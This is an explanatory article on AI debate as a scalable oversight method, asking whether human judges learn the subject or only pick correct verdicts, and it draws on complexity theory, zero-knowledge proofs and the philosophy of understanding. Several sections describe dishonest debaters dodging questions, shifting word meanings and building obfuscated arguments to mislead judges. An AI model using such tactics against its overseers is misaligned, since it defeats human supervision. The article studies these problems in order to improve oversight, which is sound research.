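# Does AI debate teach its human judges? Understanding of technical subjects, not only correct answers

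## What is AI debate, and what is the claim that it teaches the judge?

AI debate is a method for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less about the subject reads the arguments and decides which answer is correct. The judge is usually a person, but in many experiments it is a weaker AI model. Three researchers at OpenAI proposed the method in 2018 for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot check directly. Since then, researchers have mostly tested whether judges pick the right answer more often with a debate than without one.

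Some advocates of debate also claim that a person who reads a debate comes to understand the subject. This is different from picking the right answer, because a judge can do that without following much of the argument, or can follow all of it and still pick the wrong answer.

### Scalable oversight

AI developers train their systems largely on human feedback. People rate or compare a system's outputs, and training makes the outputs they prefer more likely. This works only as far as people can tell good outputs from bad ones.

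Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sorted tasks by what they require of people. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, and a system can copy them. Other tasks are ones people can't demonstrate but can judge. For example, no one can steer a robot's joints through a backflip by hand, but anyone can see whether it landed. The difficulty is with tasks whose results people can't judge even with an explanation, because the explanation is too hard to follow or its flaw is too subtle to spot.

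Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on research at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, Bowman (2023) gave the example of a language model that proposes drug molecules for a new disease. The model might draw on more of the literature than any human could, but its proposals are close to useless if nobody can tell whether they are sound. A model can make bad proposals without any intent to deceive. Irving and Askell (2019) observed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system that learns from human ratings might have no notion of truth apart from which answers people rate highest, so it can drift towards answers that only sound right.

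Asking a superhuman system to justify its behaviour may not help, because people may be no better at judging the justification than the behaviour, as Buhl and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. One proposed solution is debate, in which a second, equally capable system is rewarded for finding flaws in the first system's justification.

### The debate protocol

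In the simplest version that Irving and colleagues describe, a debate has five parts:

1. Both systems receive a question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system wins, following an instruction such as to favour whichever one said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum: one system's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

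The running example in "AI safety via debate" is a question about where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so it is ahead. The first system then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which puts Alaska ahead. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first system has no further answer, Bali wins. The judge has to weigh each point the systems raise, but does not have to think of the passport problem or its solution.

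Debate is designed in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If one system makes a false statement, its opponent can win by exposing it, so training on many such games should push both systems towards honesty. Irving and colleagues supported this idea with an analogy from complexity theory and left it to experiments to test whether it holds for human judges.

Later researchers have changed many details. In the 2018 proposal, the systems choose their own answers and may agree, whereas experimenters now usually assign one system the right answer and the other the wrong one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 write their arguments simultaneously, with three turns each and an instruction to stay within 100 words per turn. The judge therefore read a transcript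 of about 600 words, roughly the length of a short newspaper article, which gives a rough idea of how much subject matter such a debate can cover.

AI debaters are rewarded based only on the judge's verdict. In Bowman's version, if the judge ends up 75% confident in answer A, the system arguing for A receives a small positive reward and its opponent a small negative one. Neither is rewarded for what the judge learns. This training therefore encourages a debater to explain how a drug works only when the explanation helps it win.

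A transcript also covers only a small part of the subject. Irving and colleagues describe the full reason for an answer as a tree containing every relevant point and counterpoint, while a single debate follows one path through that tree. They say this is unlike ordinary human discussion, in which both sides learn from each other as they go. In their game, a system that abandons its line of argument for a better one has admitted defeat. One path can be good evidence for the answer if both debaters are strong, but it omits nearly everything an introduction to the topic would cover.

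Few people may ever read the debates. In the 2018 proposal, debate is mainly a training method, and after training the system can state its answer without a debate. Even during training, a model that predicts human verdicts could replace the human judge most of the time. Bowman did not expect debate to become a product for the general public either, and described a group of heavily trained judges that might be very small. Under these plans, if debates teach people anything, they would mostly teach those judges.

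### Consultancy and verdict accuracy

To find out whether the opposing debater makes a difference, researchers need a comparison without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues, 2023) established the usual choice, consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one of two answers while the judge asks questions. The adviser has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer, and the judge does not know whether this has happened. The set-up imitates the worst case of ordinary human feedback, in which a person hears one persuasive side and cannot check it independently. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) added a simpler baseline in which the judge answers without help from an AI.

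The standard measure in these comparisons is verdict accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. Experimenters use questions whose answers they already know, which makes scoring simple. With two possible answers, a judge who guesses will be right 50% of the time on average. When Michael and colleagues had skilled human debaters play the AI roles, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies.

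### The claim that judges learn

The clearest published statement that judges also learn the subject comes from *Scalable Oversight* (Grey and Segerie, 2024), the supervision chapter of an AI safety textbook by the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation. The chapter describes a hypothetical language model that has read every biomedical paper but sometimes invents things or tells people what they want to hear. Two copies of the model debate whether a new cancer drug is effective, and a human judge reads the transcript and decides which copy has the stronger case.

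The chapter's section on *Debate* then lists improved "human epistemics", meaning how well people form beliefs, as one of the method's benefits. Grey and Segerie argue that the judge, by reading the transcript, would learn how the drug works, what side effects to expect and whether it is likely to pass clinical trials, and so would make better-informed decisions.

The argument consists only of this imagined case, with no data or reference. The paper cites sources for several neighbouring items on the list, and it warns that one of them, the idea that debate could train more capable systems, has not yet been verified empirically. It gives neither a source nor a warning for the claim that judges learn. That claim is also in some tension with another benefit on the list, that debate lightens the judge's work by letting the judge concentrate on the key points without going into every detail.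 Both could be true if the key points happen to be the instructive ones, but it is not obvious that a method that lets the judge skip details would also teach the judge.

Debate researchers had made similar statements earlier, and in one respect stronger ones. In 2023 Samuel Bowman and Tamera Lanham drafted a research agenda for Anthropic and New York University, quoted in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2023). It aims to let a weaker judge "learn anything that the more-capable debater could fully justify to the judge". Taken literally, this covers far more than one drug, but "learn" is ambiguous. The agenda is about choosing between two answers, so it may mean only that a judge would learn *that* the drug works, whereas the textbook's judge learns *how* it works.

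Bowman was less ambiguous in his talk that December. He hoped that whenever people rely on an AI system's answer, the chain of trust would end with a human who "fully understood why that answer is correct". He makes understanding a condition of the verdict, whereas Grey and Segerie treat it as a welcome by-product. Bowman's judge is supposed to stay at 50–50 until one side has made a complete case, even if the other side has clearly argued worse. If judges always followed that rule, every confident verdict would be a sign that the judge understood at least that question. But Bowman reported that in the experiment with human debaters, judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions, so their confidence in those cases was not a sign of understanding.

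He also accepted that, by his standard, this form of debate cannot settle a question if the simplest argument for an answer is too complicated for any human judge. Irving and colleagues had a more ambitious but less educational goal. They wanted debate to work even when the complete argument is far too large to show anyone and the judge sees only a single path through it. The claim that debate teaches the judge comes from a later branch of the research, not the founding proposal, and the branches disagree about whether the method needs it.

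### Three versions of the claim

"The judge learns about the subject" can mean several things, some much easier to achieve than others. To add detail to the textbook's example, suppose the cancer drug blocks an enzyme that cells use to repair their DNA. The debater arguing for the drug cites a trial in which tumours shrank, and explains that tumours of this type have already lost their other means of repair, so the drug kills them while most healthy cells survive. The opponent replies that the trial had no comparison group, and that the drug also harms the fast-dividing cells of the bone marrow, which leaves patients anaemic.

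The weakest version of the claim is that the judge remembers facts from the transcript. A week later, without the text, the judge can still report that the drug blocks a repair enzyme and that anaemia is a side effect. The judge may not understand how these facts are connected, just as someone can know that aspirin thins the blood without knowing why.

A more demanding version of the claim is that the judge understands the mechanism behind the answer. This judge can explain why the action that kills the tumour also causes the anaemia, and can work out things neither debater mentioned. For example, the judge could infer that a tumour which regains its other means of repair will probably stop responding to the drug.

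The strongest version of the claim is that the debate helps the judge answer new questions in the same domain, which learning researchers call transfer. For example, a judge asked about a different drug for a different cancer would think to check whether the tumour has a way around the blocked step, or whether the trial had a comparison group, and would get more answers right than before reading the debate.

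These versions are ordered by difficulty, but a judge can reach a harder one without first reaching the easier ones. A judge might remember the mechanism but forget the name of the enzyme, or pick up the useful habit of asking about comparison groups without understanding how this drug works. The published statements also describe different versions. Bowman hopes for the middle one, applied to one question at a time. Grey and Segerie's example is broader. A list of side effects could be mere recall, "how the drug works" is mechanism, and their remark that people would "understand more about the problem domain" suggests transfer.

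Verdict accuracy cannot distinguish between these versions, because the verdict is a single choice between two answers. The judge makes it with the transcript in view and on the same question the debaters argued over, so it requires neither memory nor transfer. The score is also the same whether or not the judge could give a reason. If a judge has decisive grounds for the right answer on a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, and a score of 84% corresponds to *k* = 68%. That figure estimates how often the judge had a better basis than guessing, but doesn't show what that basis was.

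A judge may reach the correct verdict for reasons that have nothing to do with the subject. Irving and Askell warn about "tells" in experiments with human debaters, such as a liar's tone of voice or the extra time it takes to make up a plausible story. A judge who notices these will score well without learning about the subject. A judge who already knew the answer also gets credit for a correct verdict without having learned anything from the debate.

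A judge can also understand the subject and still reach the wrong verdict. They might understand how the drug attacks tumours, find that convincing and vote "effective", when the trials show that it doesn't help patients live longer. In an informal trial that Irving and Askell describe, on a question in theoretical computer science, the layperson judging the debate picked the lying expert because of a misunderstanding about the question. That verdict doesn't show how much computer science the layperson learned from the debate.

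To test the strongest version of the claim, an experimenter has to ask judges about something the debate left out. After the debate, Carro and colleagues asked some of their judges about a related subtopic it hadn't covered, and the rise in correct answers was too small to distinguish from chance.

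## Can a judge reach the right verdict without understanding the subject?

In principle, a judge can read very little, check one small point and still pick the right answer to a question far too hard for them to answer alone. This follows from the mathematics behind debate, but it is less clear whether it works when people judge arguments in ordinary language. An early attempt with physics puzzles had problems, partly because the judges were unfamiliar with the concepts.

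### One path through the tree

Irving and colleagues argue that although a debate follows only one path through the tree of possible arguments, that path is evidence about the rest of the tree because two strong opponents chose it. In their vacation example, if there were a stronger objection to Bali than a late passport, the system arguing for Alaska would have raised it instead. The judge can therefore infer something about the arguments that neither debater made.

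Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. If AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person, recommends a move, a novice can't tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can answer with a countermove, the first can answer that, and so on until the game ends. The novice then counts the score. If the side that made the recommended move wins, that is evidence for the move. Irving and colleagues also remark that an amateur who has watched a complete game can easily say who won, but would find it hard to say which moves were mistakes. The amateur can therefore reach the right verdict without learning most of what a Go teacher would want to teach.

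The one experiment in the 2018 paper used a machine as the judge, an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from only a few visible pixels. Given six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong digit it had to commit to in advance. With six pixels chosen this way, the right digit won on 88.9% of the images. The classifier stayed fixed throughout, so the whole improvement came from which pixels it saw. The experiment shows that verdict accuracy can rise by almost 30 percentage points while the judge learns nothing, although people, unlike this classifier, do learn from what they read.

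### What the complexity result means

The theoretical support for debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm, meaning one that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

On its own, such an algorithm can solve only the problems in a class known as P. If an adviser hands it a proposed solution to check, it can also settle problems in the class NP. Filling in a large sudoku may be very hard, for example, but checking a completed one is easy. If an opponent can then reply to the adviser, the algorithm can settle harder problems still, and every further turn adds another level. Written out, the answer to a question *q* is yes when

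∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice can open with a statement x₀, answer whatever Bob replies with a further statement x₂, and so on, so that the judge H says yes at the end. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

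The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy rather than a prediction about people. But the judge in the theorem is a short, fixed program, so its correct verdict doesn't depend on understanding the subject.

### Counting primes with a judge who can't

Their prime-counting debate illustrates this. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26, and Bob knows she is wrong. In each round, Alice must split the disputed range in two and say how many primes each half contains. Her two numbers must add up to her previous claim, so at least one is false, and Bob points to a false one.

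| Round | Alice's claims | True counts | Range Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–50: 15; 51–100: 11 | 15; 10 | 51–100 |
| 2 | 51–75: 6; 76–100: 5 | 6; 4 | 76–100 |
| 3 | 76–88: 2; 89–100: 3 | 2; 2 | 89–100 |
| 4 | 89–94: 2; 95–100: 1 | 1; 1 | 89–94 |
| 5 | 89–91: 2; 92–94: 0 | 1; 0 | 89–91 |
| 6 | 89–90: 1; 91: 1 | 1; 0 | 91 |

After six rounds, Alice has to defend the claim that 91 is prime. The judge works out that 91 is 7 times 13, and Alice loses.

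The judge has done six small additions and checked one number. They can't list the primes up to 100, don't know how to find them and haven't noticed that primes become rarer as numbers get larger. They have learned only that there aren't 26 of them, not that there are 25. If one debater had argued for 25 and the other for 26, the judge would still have picked the right answer and received full marks for accuracy.

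Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute about the primes up to a billion would take about 30 rounds and would still end with a single number. If Alice tells the truth from the start, Bob cannot win, because every range he disputes will contain exactly as many primes as she said. The method relies on Bob being able to tell which half contains the false count, because the judge accepts Alice's figure for 1–50 without checking it, on the grounds that Bob would have objected if it were wrong.

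### Can people judge words they don't understand?

Numbers are unusually easy to check. Irving and colleagues consider a harder case under the heading "Will humans understand the debates?". Two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about a proof that is thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob replies that it follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge doesn't know what most of these words mean, so the debate has to continue until the disagreement is about one small inference.

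Their example comes from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. The debaters agree that a certain "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. Bob concludes that the free functor is unique, and Alice denies it. A judge who has never heard of a functor can still rule for Bob, because the argument has a familiar form. If the prize goes to the eldest child of the town's mayor, the town has one mayor and the mayor has one eldest child, then there is one winner. Alice can't now reject a premise, because she began by saying where the *first* mistake was, which committed her to the steps before it. A mathematician would add qualifications to those premises, but the judge doesn't need to know that as long as both debaters accept them.

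Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about a judge who doesn't understand the subject. They note that people may be bad at checking logic that contains unfamiliar words. A debater might slip in a step that looks logical but has a hidden flaw, and the opponent might miss it. The debate might also be too long to follow, even if each step is easy. They imagine a debate of 100 statements and a judge who can keep only three consecutive ones in mind. In theory that is enough, just as an amateur can check a game of Go by confirming that each move is legal and then looking at the final score. But real people who can consider so little at once may make more mistakes.

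Irving and colleagues leave the matter to experiments. If people turn out to be inadequate judges for some kind of question, they want to know how the debate fails. They would accept an honest admission that the question is too hard to settle, but a debater who misled the judge could cause a disaster.

Irving and colleagues don't require the judge to learn the concepts, at least when a debater can reduce an argument to mechanical steps. They are less confident about informal reasoning, because people routinely use complex concepts in ways that nobody knows how to formalise, and there may then be no mechanical step to check. The judge may also need to understand a method of reasoning before a debater can rely on it. For example, a debater who wants to combine several pieces of weak evidence may first have to convince the judge that the relevant rules of probability are sound, which Irving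 and colleagues concede might be impossible. This requirement is narrower than understanding the subject, since a judge could know how to weigh evidence and still know very little about cancer drugs.

### Proofs that convince without explaining

Computer scientists distinguished being convinced from being informed long before anyone proposed AI debate. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced proofs conducted as a conversation. A powerful prover tries to convince a verifier who has limited computing power and asks questions. An honest prover can almost always convince the verifier of a true statement, while a dishonest one has only a tiny chance of getting a false statement accepted.

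A reader of an ordinary proof learns more than the fact that the theorem is true. Goldwasser and colleagues asked how much of this extra knowledge a prover has to communicate. For some theorems, the prover doesn't have to communicate any of it. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier becomes convinced that the statement is true and learns nothing else.

For example, suppose a prover knows how to colour a complicated map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, and wants to convince a verifier of this without revealing the colouring. The prover shuffles the three colours at random (perhaps all the red countries become blue) and puts each country's colour in a locked box. The verifier picks any border and opens the boxes for the two countries it separates. If the colours differ, the prover reshuffles the colours and locks them up again, and the verifier picks another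 border.

If no valid colouring exists, at least one border must have the same colour on both sides. On a map with 50 borders, a verifier who checks one border at random each round has at least a 2% chance of catching a cheat, so a cheat has at most about a 1 in 24,000 chance of surviving 500 rounds. An honest prover always passes, and the verifier sees only two different colours, newly shuffled each round, which reveals nothing about how to colour the map.

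Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that if secure encryption exists, every problem in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. As Blum (1986) explained in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, a mathematician could therefore give a colleague highly convincing evidence of having proved a theorem without revealing any information about the proof.

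Zero-knowledge proofs show that a judge can, in principle, reach the right verdict without understanding the subject, because a verifier can have excellent grounds for a verdict and no idea why it is true. In AI debates, by contrast, the debaters state their reasons openly, so a judge may well learn something from them. "Knowledge" in "zero-knowledge" also has a technical meaning, roughly anything the verifier could not have computed alone, which is different from understanding.

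Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study what they call verifiability without transparency, in which a person decides whether to accept a language model's claim by checking selected details, without seeing how the model produced it. In one of their examples, a conference organiser wants to know whether a long schedule has any conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's *J* requirements at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict, the check will expose it with probability at least 1/*J*, however persuasive the model is. The organiser accepts the schedule once enough checks have passed. Questions that only ask for clarification may help the organiser decide what to check next, but they don't count as evidence. An explanation that taught the organiser a lot about scheduling would therefore not count towards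 accepting the schedule.

Unlike most theorists of interactive proofs, Zhang and colleagues allow for a verifier who makes mistakes. Adding checks makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also gives a tired person more chances to reject a true one. Their guarantee requires a limit on how often people get a check wrong, and their simulations used language models in place of people. They also cite an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument, which is close to the narrow view that worried Irving and colleagues. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

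### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much of a transcript the judge has to read. In their basic procedure, Alice writes down the result of every step in a long computation. Bob either accepts it or names one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the step's number, Alice's result for it and the two earlier results it depends on, then checks whether her result follows from those two.

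For a computation with *s* steps, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, where a bit is a single yes-or-no value. For a billion steps, that is about 33 bits from a transcript of more than a billion bits. About thirty of those only identify where to look, so only three concern the problem itself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then proved that whenever debate can settle a problem efficiently, it can do so with a number of queries that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They put the figure at around 20 for an input of a million bits. They see this as good for oversight because it saves human time. But a judge who reads so little has very little from which to learn the subject.

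However, the paper assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. It lists as open questions whether the result holds without that assumption and whether debates between real language models behave this way. A bit is also a poor measure of human effort. For example, the question "Are this trial's statistics sound?" has a one-bit answer, but finding it could take a statistician all afternoon.

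### When the judge has to follow the concepts

On the other hand, a judge may need to understand the subject because people argue in words, which can have several meanings. A debater who wants to win may have to define terms and explain how things work, and the judge has to follow the explanation to see who is right. If debates generally worked like this, Bowman would be justified in hoping for a human who fully understands why each answer is correct.

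The most detailed early evidence comes from research at OpenAI in 2019, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. Human experts played the debaters and argued over problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. One problem is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into exactly that much. The researchers chose these problems partly because they require concepts that are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge. They avoided questions that the experts could answer but not explain, such as one about a slinky's odd behaviour, which is clearly visible on video.

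Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates did not reliably work, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The researchers therefore introduced a stricter format, similar to the prime-counting debate. In each round, the debaters made arguments of up to 250 characters, then picked one disputed claim and argued only about that. The judge decided the whole debate on the final, narrow claim.

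This made ambiguity a serious problem. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. "Its displacement" can mean the space the ice takes up below the waterline, which does increase, or the space the ice and trapped air take up together, which doesn't. The dishonest debater could use the first meaning if the opponent denied that displacement increases, then switch to the second if the opponent denied that water would spill.

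A judge can check the argument about functors without knowing what a functor is because each term keeps the same meaning throughout. In the iceberg argument, "displacement" changes meaning between two steps that each look fine, and a judge who doesn't understand displacement is unlikely to notice. Barnes and colleagues found that the honest debater could not reliably make the difference clear in so few characters, and they expected the problem to get much worse with less familiar concepts.

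Their remedy was cross-examination. A debater can question an earlier copy of the opponent, which hasn't seen the rest of the debate, and show the judge the answer. With human debaters, the researchers had to imitate this, for example by going back to an earlier point in the debate. If the opponent gives contradictory answers about what "displacement" means, the judge can see the contradiction without knowing any physics. But if the opponent consistently says that it means only the ice, the honest debater still has to explain why the tub overflows only if the *total* displacement increases, and the judge has to understand that explanation. Cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but it only reduces the amount of physics a judge needs.

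Even here, the judge needs only one distinction. A judge could learn that "displacement" has two meanings, use this to reach the right verdict and still be unable to explain why a floating object displaces its own weight. The physics debates support the view that judges need *some* understanding. The textbook makes the much stronger claim that judges come to understand the subject.

### Obfuscated arguments

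Some debates leave the judge with neither understanding nor a correct verdict. Suppose Bob has read that there are 25 primes up to 100 but can't count the primes in smaller ranges. He knows Alice's count of 26 is wrong, but in each round he has to guess which half contains the error. To reach 91 he must guess correctly six times, and his chance of doing so is 1 in 64. If he guesses wrong once, he will be disputing a true claim and will lose. For the primes up to a billion, with 30 rounds, his chance would be about one in a billion.

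In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater presents a long argument for a false conclusion, in which only a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument whose steps almost always pass when someone checks them.

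As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. The debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. They then argue for that claim in the same way, and so on. In the end, they are either defending something true or have accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Honest arguments did not look much better. In two partial examples, less than half of the argument contained around 30 claims, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure about one of the final claims to side with the honest debater.

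They think the problem arises because experts know things in a form that laypeople can't check. An expert's concepts make an argument short, but the expert may trust them because of long experience. Without those concepts, the argument can become so long that even the expert can't find an error in it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about AI systems. A system's own version of an argument may be short even when the version people can judge is too long for the system to produce.

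Knowing the right concept can help a judge settle a debate, as a question about water squirting from two pipes shows. Elizabeth Barnes, playing both debaters, was confident that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both pipes, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, that faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther, and she couldn't find the flaw in that argument. A judge who understood the conservation of energy could have settled the question with the perpetual motion argument alone, while one who could only check individual steps of the Bernoulli argument would probably have found nothing wrong. Barnes and colleagues still preferred debates that come down to one small claim, because they doubted that judges could weigh two large arguments in a field they don't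 understand.

Later protocols try to use the rules of the debate to exclude obfuscated arguments. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine that Alice defends a statistical assumption by saying that most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and she says that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob, her opponent, has about a one in four chance of catching her by checking one claim at random, and repeated debates will soon expose her. But if she claims only 50 papers, a single false claim could overturn the result, and Bob might have to check them all. Under the new rules, Bob can win by showing that her argument is this fragile. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses a similar condition to do without the second debater. One of its proofs works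 with a single AI system if the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements it relies on were wrong.

These rules protect the verdict by giving up on fragile arguments, including correct ones. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, and they note that all earlier theoretical work on debate does the same. A black-box judge gives fixed yes-or-no answers, so it answers a question the same way at the end of a debate as at the beginning. The theory therefore doesn't account for a judge who learns a concept early in the debate and can then check a shorter argument.

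## What counts as understanding, and how could a judge's learning be measured?

To find out whether debates teach their judges, researchers need a definition of understanding that they can turn into test questions. Philosophers have worked on the definition and education researchers on the tests. Little of this work concerns AI, but it contains most of what researchers would need to run a trial of debate.

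### Knowing that and understanding why

A person can know a fact in isolation. Someone who looks out of the window can know that it is raining without knowing why. Understanding usually takes more effort and concerns how things are connected, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Understanding* (2021). Even to understand why a cup of coffee spilled, a person has to connect the spill with something else, such as the knee that jolted the table.

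On one view, people move from knowing *that* something is so to understanding *why* when they learn its cause. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, traces this view back at least to Aristotle. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard objects that knowing the cause may not be enough. Someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides knows the cause, but most people would keep asking questions until they saw how the moon's pull could make the sea rise and fall. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, counts whether knowing the cause is enough for understanding among the most debated issues in the field.

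Alison Hills, another philosopher, thinks the missing element is a set of abilities. In her example, a person accepts on someone else's word that it is right to give money to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but may still have only a dim sense of how the two claims are related. A person who understands can reason with that relationship. Hills's list of abilities includes following someone else's explanation, explaining in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion when the premises change.

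Some philosophers doubt that these abilities are special. Kareem Khalifa, for example, thinks they are the ordinary abilities scientists use to test explanations and reject bad ones. The disagreement hardly matters for designing a test, because both sides expect a person who understands to have these abilities.

Grimm also compares understanding to having a map of what depends on what, in which changing one part changes others. For the cancer drug, the map would include the repair enzyme, the cell's other means of repair, the amount of DNA damage, how fast the cell divides and whether it survives. Someone who understands the drug can work out how changing any of these would affect the rest. A test designer can draw the map first and then write a question for each connection.

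Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding has to be true, which affects how to score the answers. Linda Zagzebski argues that it doesn't, as long as the person grasps how the pieces fit together. On her view, a judge who believes a dishonest debater's detailed and coherent account of the drug might count as understanding it. A trial of debate should still mark that judge's answers wrong, because the purpose of debate is to supervise systems that may mislead people.

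A judge can also arrive at the right explanation by luck. Pritchard imagines that a house has burned down because of faulty wiring, and that all but one of the available sources would give the owner a plausible but false explanation. The owner happens to ask the one that gives the true explanation. Pritchard and Hills think the owner now understands why the house burned down but, because of the luck involved, doesn't *know* why. Similarly, if both debaters' explanations sound equally good, a judge might happen to believe the honest one. That judge could pass every test about the drug, so a high score shows that a judge has the right explanation, but not that they could have told it apart from a false one. Verdict accuracy over many debates is better evidence of that ability, so a trial needs to measure it as well as test scores.

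### Can a debater pass understanding on?

People can pass on knowledge by telling each other things, which philosophers call testimony. A passenger who hears from a reliable person that the next train arrives at 4:15 now knows when it arrives. Myles Burnyeat, Zagzebski and Hills think understanding is harder to pass on this way, if it can be passed on this way at all. In one of Pritchard's examples, a father tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he still doesn't understand why the house burned down.

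Zagzebski argues that to understand something, each person has to grasp the connections for themselves. At best, a good teacher can recreate the conditions in which a student might do so. Hills thinks understanding is like a skill, and telling someone how to do something rarely gives them the skill.

*Testifying Understanding* takes the opposite side and argues that the pessimists concentrate on things that are hard to understand. When something is easy for anyone, or easy for people who already know enough about the subject, the paper claims that a person can come to understand it directly from what someone tells them. For example, if a late colleague says "traffic", that one word is enough, because the listener already knows how traffic delays people. On this account, the boy's problem is that he doesn't know enough about electricity, and an adult who heard the same sentence would have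 understood.

In *Moral testimony*, Hills (2019) distinguishes teaching by transmission, which gives the learner second-hand knowledge, from teaching by propagation, which gives first-hand knowledge. A debate transcript could do either. One judge might gain second-hand knowledge that the drug causes anaemia, believing it because one debater claimed it and the other didn't object. Another might follow the reasoning about bone marrow and see for themselves why anaemia is likely. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* makes a related distinction between testimony that people simply defer to and testimony in which speaker and listener cooperate, and argues that the cooperative kind can lead to moral understanding.

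This dispute doesn't settle whether debates teach. John Greco, who defends a version of Aristotle's view, concedes that every account of understanding has trouble explaining how people pass it on. But both sides have reason to expect the same transcript to teach some judges and not others, depending on what they already know. A trial therefore has to measure judges' prior knowledge, and researchers can't infer that judges learned something from the presence of a good explanation in the transcript alone.

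### From abilities to test questions

Education researchers often measure understanding with concept inventories, which are usually multiple-choice tests of the central ideas in a subject. The best-known is probably the Force Concept Inventory in physics. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) explain in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* that developers interview students to find common mistakes, then use those as the wrong options. Students who have mainly memorised definitions and formulas tend to do badly. In a trial of debate, the wrong options could come from the dishonest debater's claims, so the test would also detect judges whom that debater had misled.

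The table shows how Hills's abilities could become questions about the cancer drug, along with a recall question and two transfer questions. Most would have four options, but the one in which judges give an explanation would be open-ended.

| What it tests | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | What does the drug block? | An enzyme that cells use to repair DNA |
| Following an explanation | Someone explains that the drug blocks the enzyme in every cell, so the tumour dies and most healthy cells survive. Which step is missing? | Healthy cells have another means of repair, which the tumour has lost |
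| Giving an explanation | In up to 100 words, explain why the drug causes anaemia. | It affects all cells; damage builds up fastest in cells that divide quickly; these include the marrow cells that make red blood cells |
| Changed premises | Suppose a patient was born without the other means of repair in any cell. What would the drug do? | It would kill healthy cells throughout the body, as well as the tumour |
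| Near transfer | A new drug blocks a different repair enzyme. Which of these four tumours is most likely to respond? | The one that has lost its other way of doing that enzyme's job |
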